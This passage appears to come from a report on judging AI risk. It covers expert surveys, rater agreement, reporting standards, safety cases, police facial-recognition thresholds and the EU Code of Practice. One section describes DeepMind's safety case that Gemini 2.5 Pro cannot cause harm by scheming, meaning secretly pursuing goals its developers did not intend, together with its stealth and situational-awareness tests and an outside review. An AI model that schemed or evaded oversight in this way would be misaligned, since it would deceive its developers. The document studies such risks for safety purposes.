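The experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. For weapons and cyberattacks, the 95% interval for the group's average estimate was 15.1% to 27.5%. If all 84 experts in that field answered, an interval this wide implies that individual estimates had a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points, so many must have been far from the average of about 21%.

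Each expert rated only risks in their own areas of expertise, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. The ranking may therefore partly reflect who rated which risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting.

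The meaning of "catastrophic" matters just as much, because the scale puts a million deaths on the same level as a loss of $100 billion. That works out to $100,000 per death, compared with $10 million in most of Wisakanto and colleagues' levels. Someone who reads "21%" may picture a million deaths when many of the experts had a financial loss in mind. Saeri and colleagues had raised the financial limit from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. As a result, a loss of $50 billion has no level. The labels also differ, so an accident with 200 deaths is "severe" in the Delphi study and "tragic" in the framework.

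### When a rating is the better choice

A rating is often better than a single figure when the evidence supports only an order-of-magnitude estimate at most. Even then, a single level may be too precise. If an estimate of 3 in 1,000 could be ten times too high or too low, the range covers three of the framework's likelihood levels, and the evaluator should name all three.

Krisper would replace matrices with numerical ranges and probability distributions. The case for this is strong when harms are measured in deaths or dollars, because an evaluator can fit a range to the evidence instead of forcing it into a fixed band. But fixed levels are quicker to use and make it easier to compare the work of several assessors. An evaluator can report the range and add the level as a label.

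Ratings are even more useful when harms have no common unit. People are unlikely to agree on how many stolen medical records are as bad as one rigged election, but they may agree that one privacy breach is worse than another. The Ministry of Defence's guidance supports a single matrix for different kinds of loss if people can express them all in common terms, such as money. Otherwise, the evaluator should rate each kind of harm separately. The scale must also cover the harm being rated. The Delphi study asked about the welfare of AI systems, but its scale covered only harm to people, institutions, property and the environment. Saeri and colleagues therefore warn against reading the low ratings as a sign that the issue is unimportant.

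Ratings also help to decide which scenarios in a long list deserve a closer look, but they are a poor basis for dividing up a safety budget. According to an international standard quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, no particular number of low risks adds up to a medium one. A company with 100 low risks and one high risk therefore cannot tell from the ratings whether to worry more about the low risks together or the high one. Ratings also leave out what a remedy would cost and how much it would reduce the risk. Spending $100,000 to remove most of a medium risk may prevent more harm than spending the same amount to barely reduce a high one.

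## How is qualitative judgement recorded so that others can check it?

Two assessors can both rate a risk "low", one because they think the harm unlikely and the other because they think it likely but slight. A reader who sees only the rating cannot tell which reason each assessor had, or whether both relied on the same faulty test. Outsiders cannot repeat a judgement as they would a count, but they can check it if the assessors wrote down how they reached it.

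### What to write down

Suppose the hospital group asks three specialists whether parents could safely use its chatbot alone at night. An invented record of their judgement might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | At 50,000 answers a month, will any child need hospital treatment within a year because a parent followed the chatbot's advice? |
| Evidence seen | Transcripts of the 14 harmful answers; nothing on what parents do after reading an answer |
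| Judges and their interests | Two children's doctors employed by the hospital; a pharmacist whom the chatbot's developer pays for advice |
| Separate views before discussion | 90%, 70% and 20% likely |
| Conclusion and reasons | Probably yes, because 11 of the 14 harmful answers concerned doses for children |
| Dissent | The pharmacist stays at 20% and expects parents to check the packet |
| What would change the conclusion | No harmful answers to 3,000 new questions about children's doses |

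If the record contained only the conclusion, a reader would not know that one of the three specialists, the pharmacist, disagreed, or that the developer pays the pharmacist. The pharmacist may still be right, but the hospital might ask a second one. The specialists give their first views separately, as in expert elicitation. The hospital can see from the last row when it should reopen the question.

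Evaluators' interests also matter, since many evaluators depend on AI companies for access to models. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risks before release, has published some of its reports independently of the developers.

### Rubrics and agreement between raters

A rubric is a written rule for turning evidence into a score. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used one in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to judge how fully three AI companies had described their tests for chemical and biological risks. For each item, the rubric listed what a company had to include for partial credit and what more it needed for full credit.

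The researchers still had to use judgement, so they recorded it. For most tests, two of them scored every item separately, noted the passages that supported each score and wrote a short reason. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote, and asked the companies for comments before finalising the scores. They also published their reasons, so a reader who disputes a score can see the reasoning behind it.

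When two people have scored the same items, an evaluator can measure how consistently they applied the rubric. Suppose two doctors each judge the same 200 chatbot answers:

| | Doctor B: harmful | Doctor B: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: harmful | 10 | 6 |
| Doctor A: harmless | 4 | 180 |

They agree on 190 of the 200 answers, or 95%. But most answers are harmless, so they would often agree by luck. Doctor A calls 8% of answers harmful and doctor B 7%. If they had handed out those labels at random, they would have agreed on a share of

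0.08 × 0.07 + 0.92 × 0.93 = 0.861

Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over luck that the raters achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.95 − 0.861) / (1 − 0.861), or about 0.64, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. It is a useful warning against relying on the raw agreement of 0.95 alone, because the doctors agreed on only half of the 20 answers that at least one of them called harmful.

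Kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as the raters. If each doctor had called half of the answers harmful, the same 95% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.90. An evaluator should therefore publish the whole table. A low kappa often means the rubric is vague, in which case the evaluator can rewrite it and have the doctors score a new set of answers. A high kappa does not prove that the scores are right, since two doctors with the same training may overlook the same danger.

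### Reporting checklists

Reed and colleagues' rubric came from STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed in consultation with 23 experts (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). It has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. Some cover basic facts, such as the number of questions and the model version. Others concern judgement, including how far human graders agreed, whether anyone disputed the interpretation of the results, and what evidence would have led to a different conclusion.

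Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the 23 criteria in their comparison were partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. No report gave an example question or fully described how the company had drawn out the model's abilities. None specified what results would have changed its conclusions about the model, although Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, and their reporting may have improved since then.

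Missing details can change how a reader interprets a score. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting in which they had to choose one correct answer. When the test's designers later required the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier format had not shown. OpenAI had disclosed the format but had not explained how it might affect the result.

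STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test, so a company could meet every criterion while describing a poor test. But outsiders would then have the information they need to criticise the test.

### Choices that look technical

Even a detailed report may present a value judgement as a technical matter. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused a dangerous task, which left it unclear whether the model could have done the task. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes because it preferred overestimating the model's abilities to missing one.

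How evaluators count refusals can make a large difference to a model's score. If a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 35 and refuses 25, its score is 65% when refusals count as successes, 40% when they count as failures and 53% when they are left out. More testing of the same kind will not show which figure to use, because that depends on whether it would be worse for the score to be too high or too low.

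Martino Lena considers OpenAI's choice defensible but wants companies to identify such decisions as value judgements. Under the proposal, the EU's AI Office would keep a public list of the points in a model's life where these judgements arise. Companies would record what they decided at each point and why. The regulator could then compare the records and spot unusual choices more easily, without prescribing the answer. A company could still give an empty reason, and new kinds of test would involve choices not yet on the list.

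### The parts of a safety case

A safety case goes further than a checklist because it sets out how the evidence is supposed to support the conclusion. One common format has claims, the arguments that connect them, and evidence for the lowest-level claims. Safety engineers call an objection that could defeat a claim a defeater. A small safety case for the hospital's chatbot might run as follows:

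- Main claim: when a pharmacist checks every answer, no more than 1 in 1,000 answers that patients receive is harmful.
- Argument: a harmful answer reaches a patient only if the chatbot writes it and the pharmacist misses it.
- Claim about the chatbot: it writes at most 12 harmful answers per 1,000. The evidence is the test with 14 in 2,000, where the upper end of the Wilson interval was 11.7 per 1,000.
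- Claim about the pharmacists: they miss at most about 5% of harmful answers. The evidence is a trial in which they caught 196 of 200 harmful answers that the evaluator had planted.

Multiplying 12 per 1,000 by 5% gives 0.6 per 1,000, which is below the limit. But if half of real patients' questions concern children, the chatbot would write about 28 harmful answers per 1,000 and the pharmacists would miss 1.4 of them. This objection, if correct, would make the main claim false. The hospital could address it by sending all questions about children straight to a pharmacist, since the chatbot gave only 1.7 harmful answers per 1,000 on the other questions.

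A second objection is that pharmacists who know they are in a trial may read more carefully than they would at the end of a long shift. The hospital could test this by planting errors during ordinary work. Until it does, the safety case should list the objection as unresolved. The hospital should also record the chatbot's version and the pharmacists' workload, because a change in either could invalidate the evidence.

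AI developers have much less experience with safety cases than engineers in older industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers start producing them but warns that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous abilities. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds significant limitations in how AI alignment researchers have adapted the method.

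### DeepMind's argument about scheming

Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind claimed that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these. As part of its evidence, DeepMind reported that Gemini passed only 2 of 5 stealth tests and 3 of 11 situational awareness tests.

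*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of outsiders spent about four person-months checking DeepMind's argument. The reviewers were mostly from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, with one from SaferAI. They first had trouble establishing what the argument covered. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

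The reviewers then looked for severe harm that had not required stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion limit, and both incidents were accidents. But the CrowdStrike case shows that one bad change can get past ordinary checks and do great damage, which weakens DeepMind's claim that a model would need exceptional stealth.

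The test results were also ambiguous, because a model that does not use information about its situation may be unable to or may have chosen not to. The reviewers considered giving the evidence numerical weights but decided that these would be too subjective, so they used verbal categories. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did not reliably show the relevant abilities in these tests, and only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use.

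Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset developers' bias towards showing that it is safe. They also judged the document by the standards of a deployment decision, although DeepMind may have intended it only as research. Their findings are a good reason not to approve a deployment on this safety case alone, but they are not evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise.

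### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considered whether the company's models could automate research and so speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. It concluded that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was "very low" because Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, was far from able to automate the necessary work.

Anthropic's tests had become too easy to settle whether Opus 4.6 matched an entry-level researcher. Anthropic would have ruled this out if the model had scored below 0.6 on one set of research tasks, but it scored 0.613. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting tools. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought it could.

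METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. According to the review, the lowest answer available in the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer. If all 16 had meant 45%, few readers would call the risk very low.

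Five of the 16 employees surveyed had at first given an answer above the lowest. Anthropic contacted only those five, and four of them then gave the lowest answer. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted that person as a no. The survey's title and wording suggested which result the company expected. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed its employees to change their answers, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

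The argument also had a gap, because AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Even a perfect survey about replacing researchers would not have ruled this out.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the absence of credible reports of automated research after months of public use. With only Anthropic's original evidence, it would probably have disagreed. METR rated several issues "significant" but none "critical", which would mean an issue that changed its view of the conclusion. Because outside evidence already supported that conclusion, the lack of critical ratings does not show that Anthropic's original evidence was sufficient.

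METR also recorded that its independence was limited because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though Anthropic did not and removed nothing. METR wants Anthropic to be able to remove only sensitive information in future. METR's criticism was specific to this argument, since its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had found the evidence in another Anthropic report generally clear.

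### Arguments or fixed triggers

Anthropic sets the rules for its own reports. Earlier versions of its policy specified safeguards for each level of ability and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place. Version 3, introduced in February 2026, relies more on written argument. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each published report must describe the ways the company's models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about their abilities and the safeguards in place. It must also assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

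Staff look for weaknesses in the draft, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer then approve it. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if it concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated research and the published report omits information that readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, can also request one. The Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, according to a commentator's blog post, *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). Outside reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their criticisms if they protect confidential information.

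Anthropic says it moved away from fixed triggers because tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or set off expensive safeguards too early, and because a list of safeguards for future models soon becomes too rigid. Williams and Freund add in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old rules gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force it to pause.

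The case against the change is that a company can more easily explain away an argument than a number. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may disagree about what makes a good risk assessment. Williams and Freund think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they note that the company still largely assesses its own work. They worried less about dropping the commitment than other critics did, partly because it had an escape clause and they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Their overall view became more positive as they studied the policy, mainly because they think the Risk Reports and a new public list of safety goals add significant value and help make up for the changes.

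The February report partly supports both sides. A rule that treated any score above 0.6 as proof of danger would have required safeguards on a model whose risk METR agreed was very low. But the argument Anthropic used instead relied on a badly designed survey, and it took an outside review to show this. Whether the policy requires such a review depends on Anthropic's own judgement of whether a model is below the threshold, which is the judgement outsiders most need to check. The policy did not require this review because Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold.

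A company can keep some of the benefits of both approaches. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing in advance the combination of results that would indicate a higher risk, without promising to act on those results automatically. If a model then produced them and the company still rated the risk as low, it would have to explain why it had changed its mind.

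## How does the use of a system change the risk that is acceptable?

A company has to decide how much harm it will accept before it can say which test results would worry it, and that amount depends on how people use the system. Suppose face-matching software wrongly reports a match in 1 of every 100 searches for people who are not in its database. Someone using it to label a photo album can quickly delete the wrong name, but in a murder inquiry the same mistake may lead the police to investigate an innocent person.

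### The cheapest operating threshold

When people can put a cost on each kind of error, they can calculate where to set the operating threshold. Suppose a system estimates the probability *p* that a scan shows a tumour. If the hospital calls the patient back, it risks a false alarm, which costs *F*. If it does nothing, it risks a miss, which costs *M*. Calling the patient back has the lower expected cost when

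p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the operating threshold that minimises expected cost. If a missed tumour is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary second scan, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. If a false alarm is 20 times as bad as a miss, as it might be when police arrest someone for a minor theft, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%.

If 100 patients each have a 10% chance of a tumour, calling them all back causes about 90 false alarms, which do 90 units of harm, while calling none back causes about 10 misses, which do 200. If 100 people each have a 10% chance of being the thief, arresting them all does about 1,800 units of harm and arresting none does 10.

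The formula assumes that the probabilities are accurate, so that about one in ten patients with a score of 10% really has a tumour. It also assumes that correct decisions do no harm and that all misses are equally bad, although missing a fast-growing tumour is worse than missing a slow-growing one. The formula gives only the best setting for a system, and even at that setting, a poor system may do more harm than having no system.

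### Police facial recognition in Britain

British police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* (2025). The searches compare images from sources such as security cameras and phones with about 19 million photographs of people in custody. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and can leave out those that score below a threshold.

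The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested this software for *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), using pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. The false match rate is the share of those 3,914 searches that returned anyone.

| Threshold | Correct match found | False match rate, everyone | False match rate, Black women | False match rate, white women |
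|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

Police can choose a threshold by comparing the total harm from errors at each setting. They can't just set it to 5% or 95%, because a similarity score of 0.80 does not mean an 80% probability. Suppose half of 1,000 searches are for people in the database. At 0.85, the software misses 13 people and makes 1 false match. At 0.80, it misses 5 and makes about 14 false matches. If a miss is as bad as 20 false matches, 0.80 is the best of the five settings, narrowly ahead of 0.75. If a false match is as bad as 20 misses, 0.85 is the best. The best setting rises to 0.90 only if police consider a false match at least roughly 30 times as bad as a miss.

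How likely a match is to include the right person also depends on whom the police are looking for. If one search in ten is for somebody in the database, then at a threshold of 0.80, a search that returns a match will include the right person about 99% of the time for white women but about 53% of the time for Black women.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. That ratio comes from rates of 9.9% and 0.1%, and it is imprecise because the standard error for white volunteers was as large as their false match rate, as one would expect if a single volunteer had produced all the group's false matches. The difference between Black and white volunteers is still far too large to be due to chance.

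Real searches differ from the test. The police database is about 100 times larger, which gives the software more chances to find a lookalike. The volunteers' photographs were generally good, while images from street cameras are often blurred. But the test database had equal numbers of men and women from each of three ethnic groups. White men make up about 69% of arrests among those groups, so a real database probably has a smaller share of Black women for the software to confuse with one another. The National Physical Laboratory estimated that if searches followed the pattern of arrests, at a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be the subject of about 1% of searches but would make up 9% of the top-ranked false matches.

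### The dispute over the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold to reduce it, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained of getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 such searches to 3,500.

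The Home Office and the council would not say what threshold police now use. But the Home Office says that the operational setting finds a true match in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's tests, the rate was that high only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups were large.

The complaint does not show how many of the lost leads were correct. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 of every 100 correct matches, a much smaller drop than the police saw. Perhaps most of the lost leads were wrong, which would make the higher threshold an improvement. But if correct matches score much lower on blurred images, the higher threshold may have left many suspects unidentified. Police could have checked by following up a sample of the lost leads.

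A high threshold also affects groups unequally. At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches, but it found 98% of the Asian volunteers in the database, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers.

A low threshold is easier to defend if people catch the false matches. The Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check each match, and that police treat it as a lead, never as evidence. If these checks stopped 95% of false matches from going further, they would cut the expected harm from each false match by a factor of 20. But Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of a Guardian story, reports that inspectors found that some investigators did not know that matches were not evidence, and that some had acted on matches without making enough further enquiries.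 Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned because of a false match.

Other police uses call for different limits. In a search after a crime, a false match harms somebody in the database, who may never find out. When an officer photographs someone in the street and searches for them immediately, a false match harms the person photographed. Live cameras scan everyone who walks past, and almost none of them are wanted. Computer Weekly reports that another company's software falsely matched about 1 in 6,000 people in an earlier laboratory test, using a watchlist of 10,000 faces. At that rate, a camera that scanned 60,000 shoppers would wrongly flag about ten of them, compared with about 1,600 at a false match rate of 2.7%.

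Better software can make the choice easier. The replacement software tested in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) made no errors on the same images across a range of thresholds. By the rule of three, 3,914 searches without a false match are consistent with a false match rate of up to about 0.08%. The true upper limit is higher, because the searches used several pictures of each volunteer. Police forces will be able to adopt the new software from 2027, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

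### Limits in other fields

Some industries set a numerical limit on the risk that remains after all precautions. European and US aviation regulators expect any single type of failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They reached this figure by taking a target of one such accident in 10 million flight hours and dividing it among the 100 such types of failure they assumed an aircraft might have. For nuclear power, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one severely damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

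Engineers show that an airliner meets the limit by combining the failure rates of its parts, because testing it directly would take three billion flight hours. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. AI developers cannot rely on this calculation when one model checks another, because models with similar training often make the same mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body, adds that aviation limits rest on data and well-understood failures, while AI may fail in ways nobody has seen before.

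Britain also has a more flexible rule that employers must reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a coal mine, the Court of Appeal explained that an employer can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a filter would prevent 100 harmful chatbot answers a year, and the hospital values preventing each one at $1,000. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would justify spending up to $100,000 a year. Under the British rule, the hospital would probably have to buy the filter even if it cost $150,000 a year, but not if it cost $5 million a year.

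On its own, this rule could allow a very dangerous system to stay in use if no affordable precaution exists. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore also uses two thresholds. It generally regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

A third option is to require a system to do at least as well as a competent human. The tumour-detection system described earlier missed 8 of 100 tumours and wrongly flagged 45 of 900 healthy scans. Suppose radiologists would miss 10 and wrongly flag 27. The system finds two more tumours but raises 18 more false alarms, so it is better only if a missed tumour is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. Someone therefore still has to decide how bad each error is. They also have to choose which human to compare the system with, since a specialist in the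 morning would set a different standard from a tired junior doctor at night.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Most developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, define their limits by what a model can do. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares these capability thresholds with risk thresholds. A capability threshold might be the ability to carry out a whole cyberattack without human help. A risk threshold might be an increase of one percentage point in the yearly chance of a cyberattack that costs $1 billion.

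Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. For example, a company might accept at most $20 million a year in extra losses from ransomware. It estimates that an AI model able to solve an easy hacking task would add $8 million in losses, one able to solve a medium task $18 million, and one able to solve a hard task $38 million. The medium task is just within the limit, but such estimates can be wrong by a factor of several, so the company might leave a safety margin by requiring extra safeguards once a model can solve the easy task.

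A capability threshold can become outdated even if the AI model does not change. If twice as many criminals start using the model, the expected loss may double. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 10 of the 12 developers scored 10% or less on monitoring such changes.

All 12 developers also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Meta scored highest, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. Meta describes the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, and xAI gives figures for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage), but neither combines the harm with a probability. No developer has documented a process for setting its limits or specified a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

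The scores describe only published policies. A company may have stricter limits that it keeps private, but outsiders cannot hold it to them. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 policy, and the reviewers used an aspirational standard based on industries such as nuclear power.

The review also found that OpenAI and Anthropic allowed themselves to consider competitors' practices. Anthropic wrote in its policy at the time that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without them, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all.

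### Who should decide?

The laboratory's tests can show what police gain and lose by lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80. Suppose they run 1,000 searches for white men and 1,000 for Black women, and half of each group are in the database. At the lower threshold, the software would find the right person in about 9 more of the searches for white men, with no more false matches, and in about 7 more of the searches for Black women, with about 44 more false matches. Further tests cannot show whether this trade-off is fair, because that depends on how much solving a crime matters compared with casting suspicion on an innocent person, and on whether one group should bear most of the mistakes.

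The laboratory's definition of fairness also involves a judgement. It counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. At 0.85, the false match rates of 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women met this standard, but they might not have with more volunteers.

Developers and police forces know their systems best, but they benefit from a generous risk limit while other people bear much of the harm. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum wants a discussion among everyone involved, from developers to users. A regulator needs the facts to take part. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, more than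 a year after police chiefs did.

The British government plans to pass a law on police facial recognition and create a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) drew on a public consultation, a survey of 3,920 adults and meetings with under-represented groups. Those meetings matter because a majority might accept a false match rate that mostly affects other people.

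It also matters when the limit on risk is chosen, because people who have already seen the result can move the limit to fit it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) places the choice of criteria in the planning stage, before anyone analyses the risk. The police chiefs changed their threshold after seeing how many leads they had lost. That may have been a reasonable response to new evidence, but they had published no limit on false matches against which anyone could judge the change.

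## What do different jurisdictions require of general-purpose AI models?

Lawmakers have mostly let developers set the limits on risk for general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many kinds of task. The EU requires developers of the most advanced models to keep risks acceptable, but lets them define "acceptable". California defines how much harm counts as a catastrophe but sets no limit on its likelihood. China has a standard with a pass mark, but it applies to a test of what a model writes, not to the chance of a catastrophe.

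The laws also differ in which models they cover. If a model's training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the EU's AI Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. California's law applies only above 10^26 operations. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore face the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models but fall outside California's law.

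A fixed number like this is easy to check, but it can soon become outdated. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules expected them to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the 10^25 threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on July 10, 2025, provides that detail. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary tool. Developers that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while others must show this in another way. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft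 and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

Measure 3.4 of that chapter requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). The estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The Code's examples include a score of "moderate" or "critical", a matrix entry that combines "unlikely" with "high", and a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros. A developer can therefore comply by writing either "unlikely" or "0.1% to 1% a year", but the AI Office can use only the second in calculations.

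Measure 4.1 of the Code is stricter about the limits. For each systemic risk, the developer must normally define tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The developer may also, but need not, use estimates of risk to define them.

The developer must also explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. Koessler and colleagues would base this explanation on risk thresholds, but the Code allows an explanation entirely in words. A company could write that a model below its hacking tier "would not materially assist" criminals, without estimating how many more attacks would succeed.

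A developer may use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, except for four risks the Code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Using other criteria is helpful for risks to fundamental rights, where the harm has no agreed unit.

### The safety margin

Signatories must also leave a safety margin between the estimate and the limit to allow for error. Measure 4.1 requires the margin to account for possible changes in the model's abilities, weaknesses in the tests, and the chance that someone will bypass the safeguards. The Code gives no formula or minimum size for the margin.

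Suppose a developer sets a tier at solving 50% of a type of hacking task, and its model solves 88 of 200 sample tasks, or 44%. The simple 95% interval runs from about 37% to 51%, so the model could have reached the tier but scored below 50% by chance. Outside testers with better tools have also raised the scores of the developer's earlier models by about 5 percentage points. If the developer allows 7 points for chance and 5 for weak elicitation, it should treat any score above 38% as reaching the tier and apply that tier's safeguards to this model.

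Another developer might choose a margin of 3 points and conclude that the same model is safely below the tier. The Code requires that developer to justify its margin, and the AI Office could reject the justification, but neither the Act nor the Code specifies how large the margin must be.

A developer may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, or if it can reasonably foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to take steps such as adding safeguards or restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, and then assess the risks again. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give this estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state their assumptions. Signatories and the Commission have discussed how to improve such forecasts,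 according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*.

The Code requires more detail in the developer's report to the AI Office than in the estimate itself. The report must explain what is uncertain about how people will use the model, and under what conditions the case for releasing it would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Signatories must therefore give the AI Office, though not necessarily the public, the kind of detail that Reed and colleagues found missing from company reports. They may redact it only where national security laws require them to.

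The case for this flexibility is that nobody can yet estimate many of these risks precisely, so whether a company met a legal limit of, say, 1 in 10,000 a year would depend mostly on which experts it had hired. The disadvantage is that each company proposes the standard for judging its own model. The AI Office can partly correct for this because it receives reports from many developers and can ask why one company's margin is much smaller than another's.

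### What the Commission can enforce

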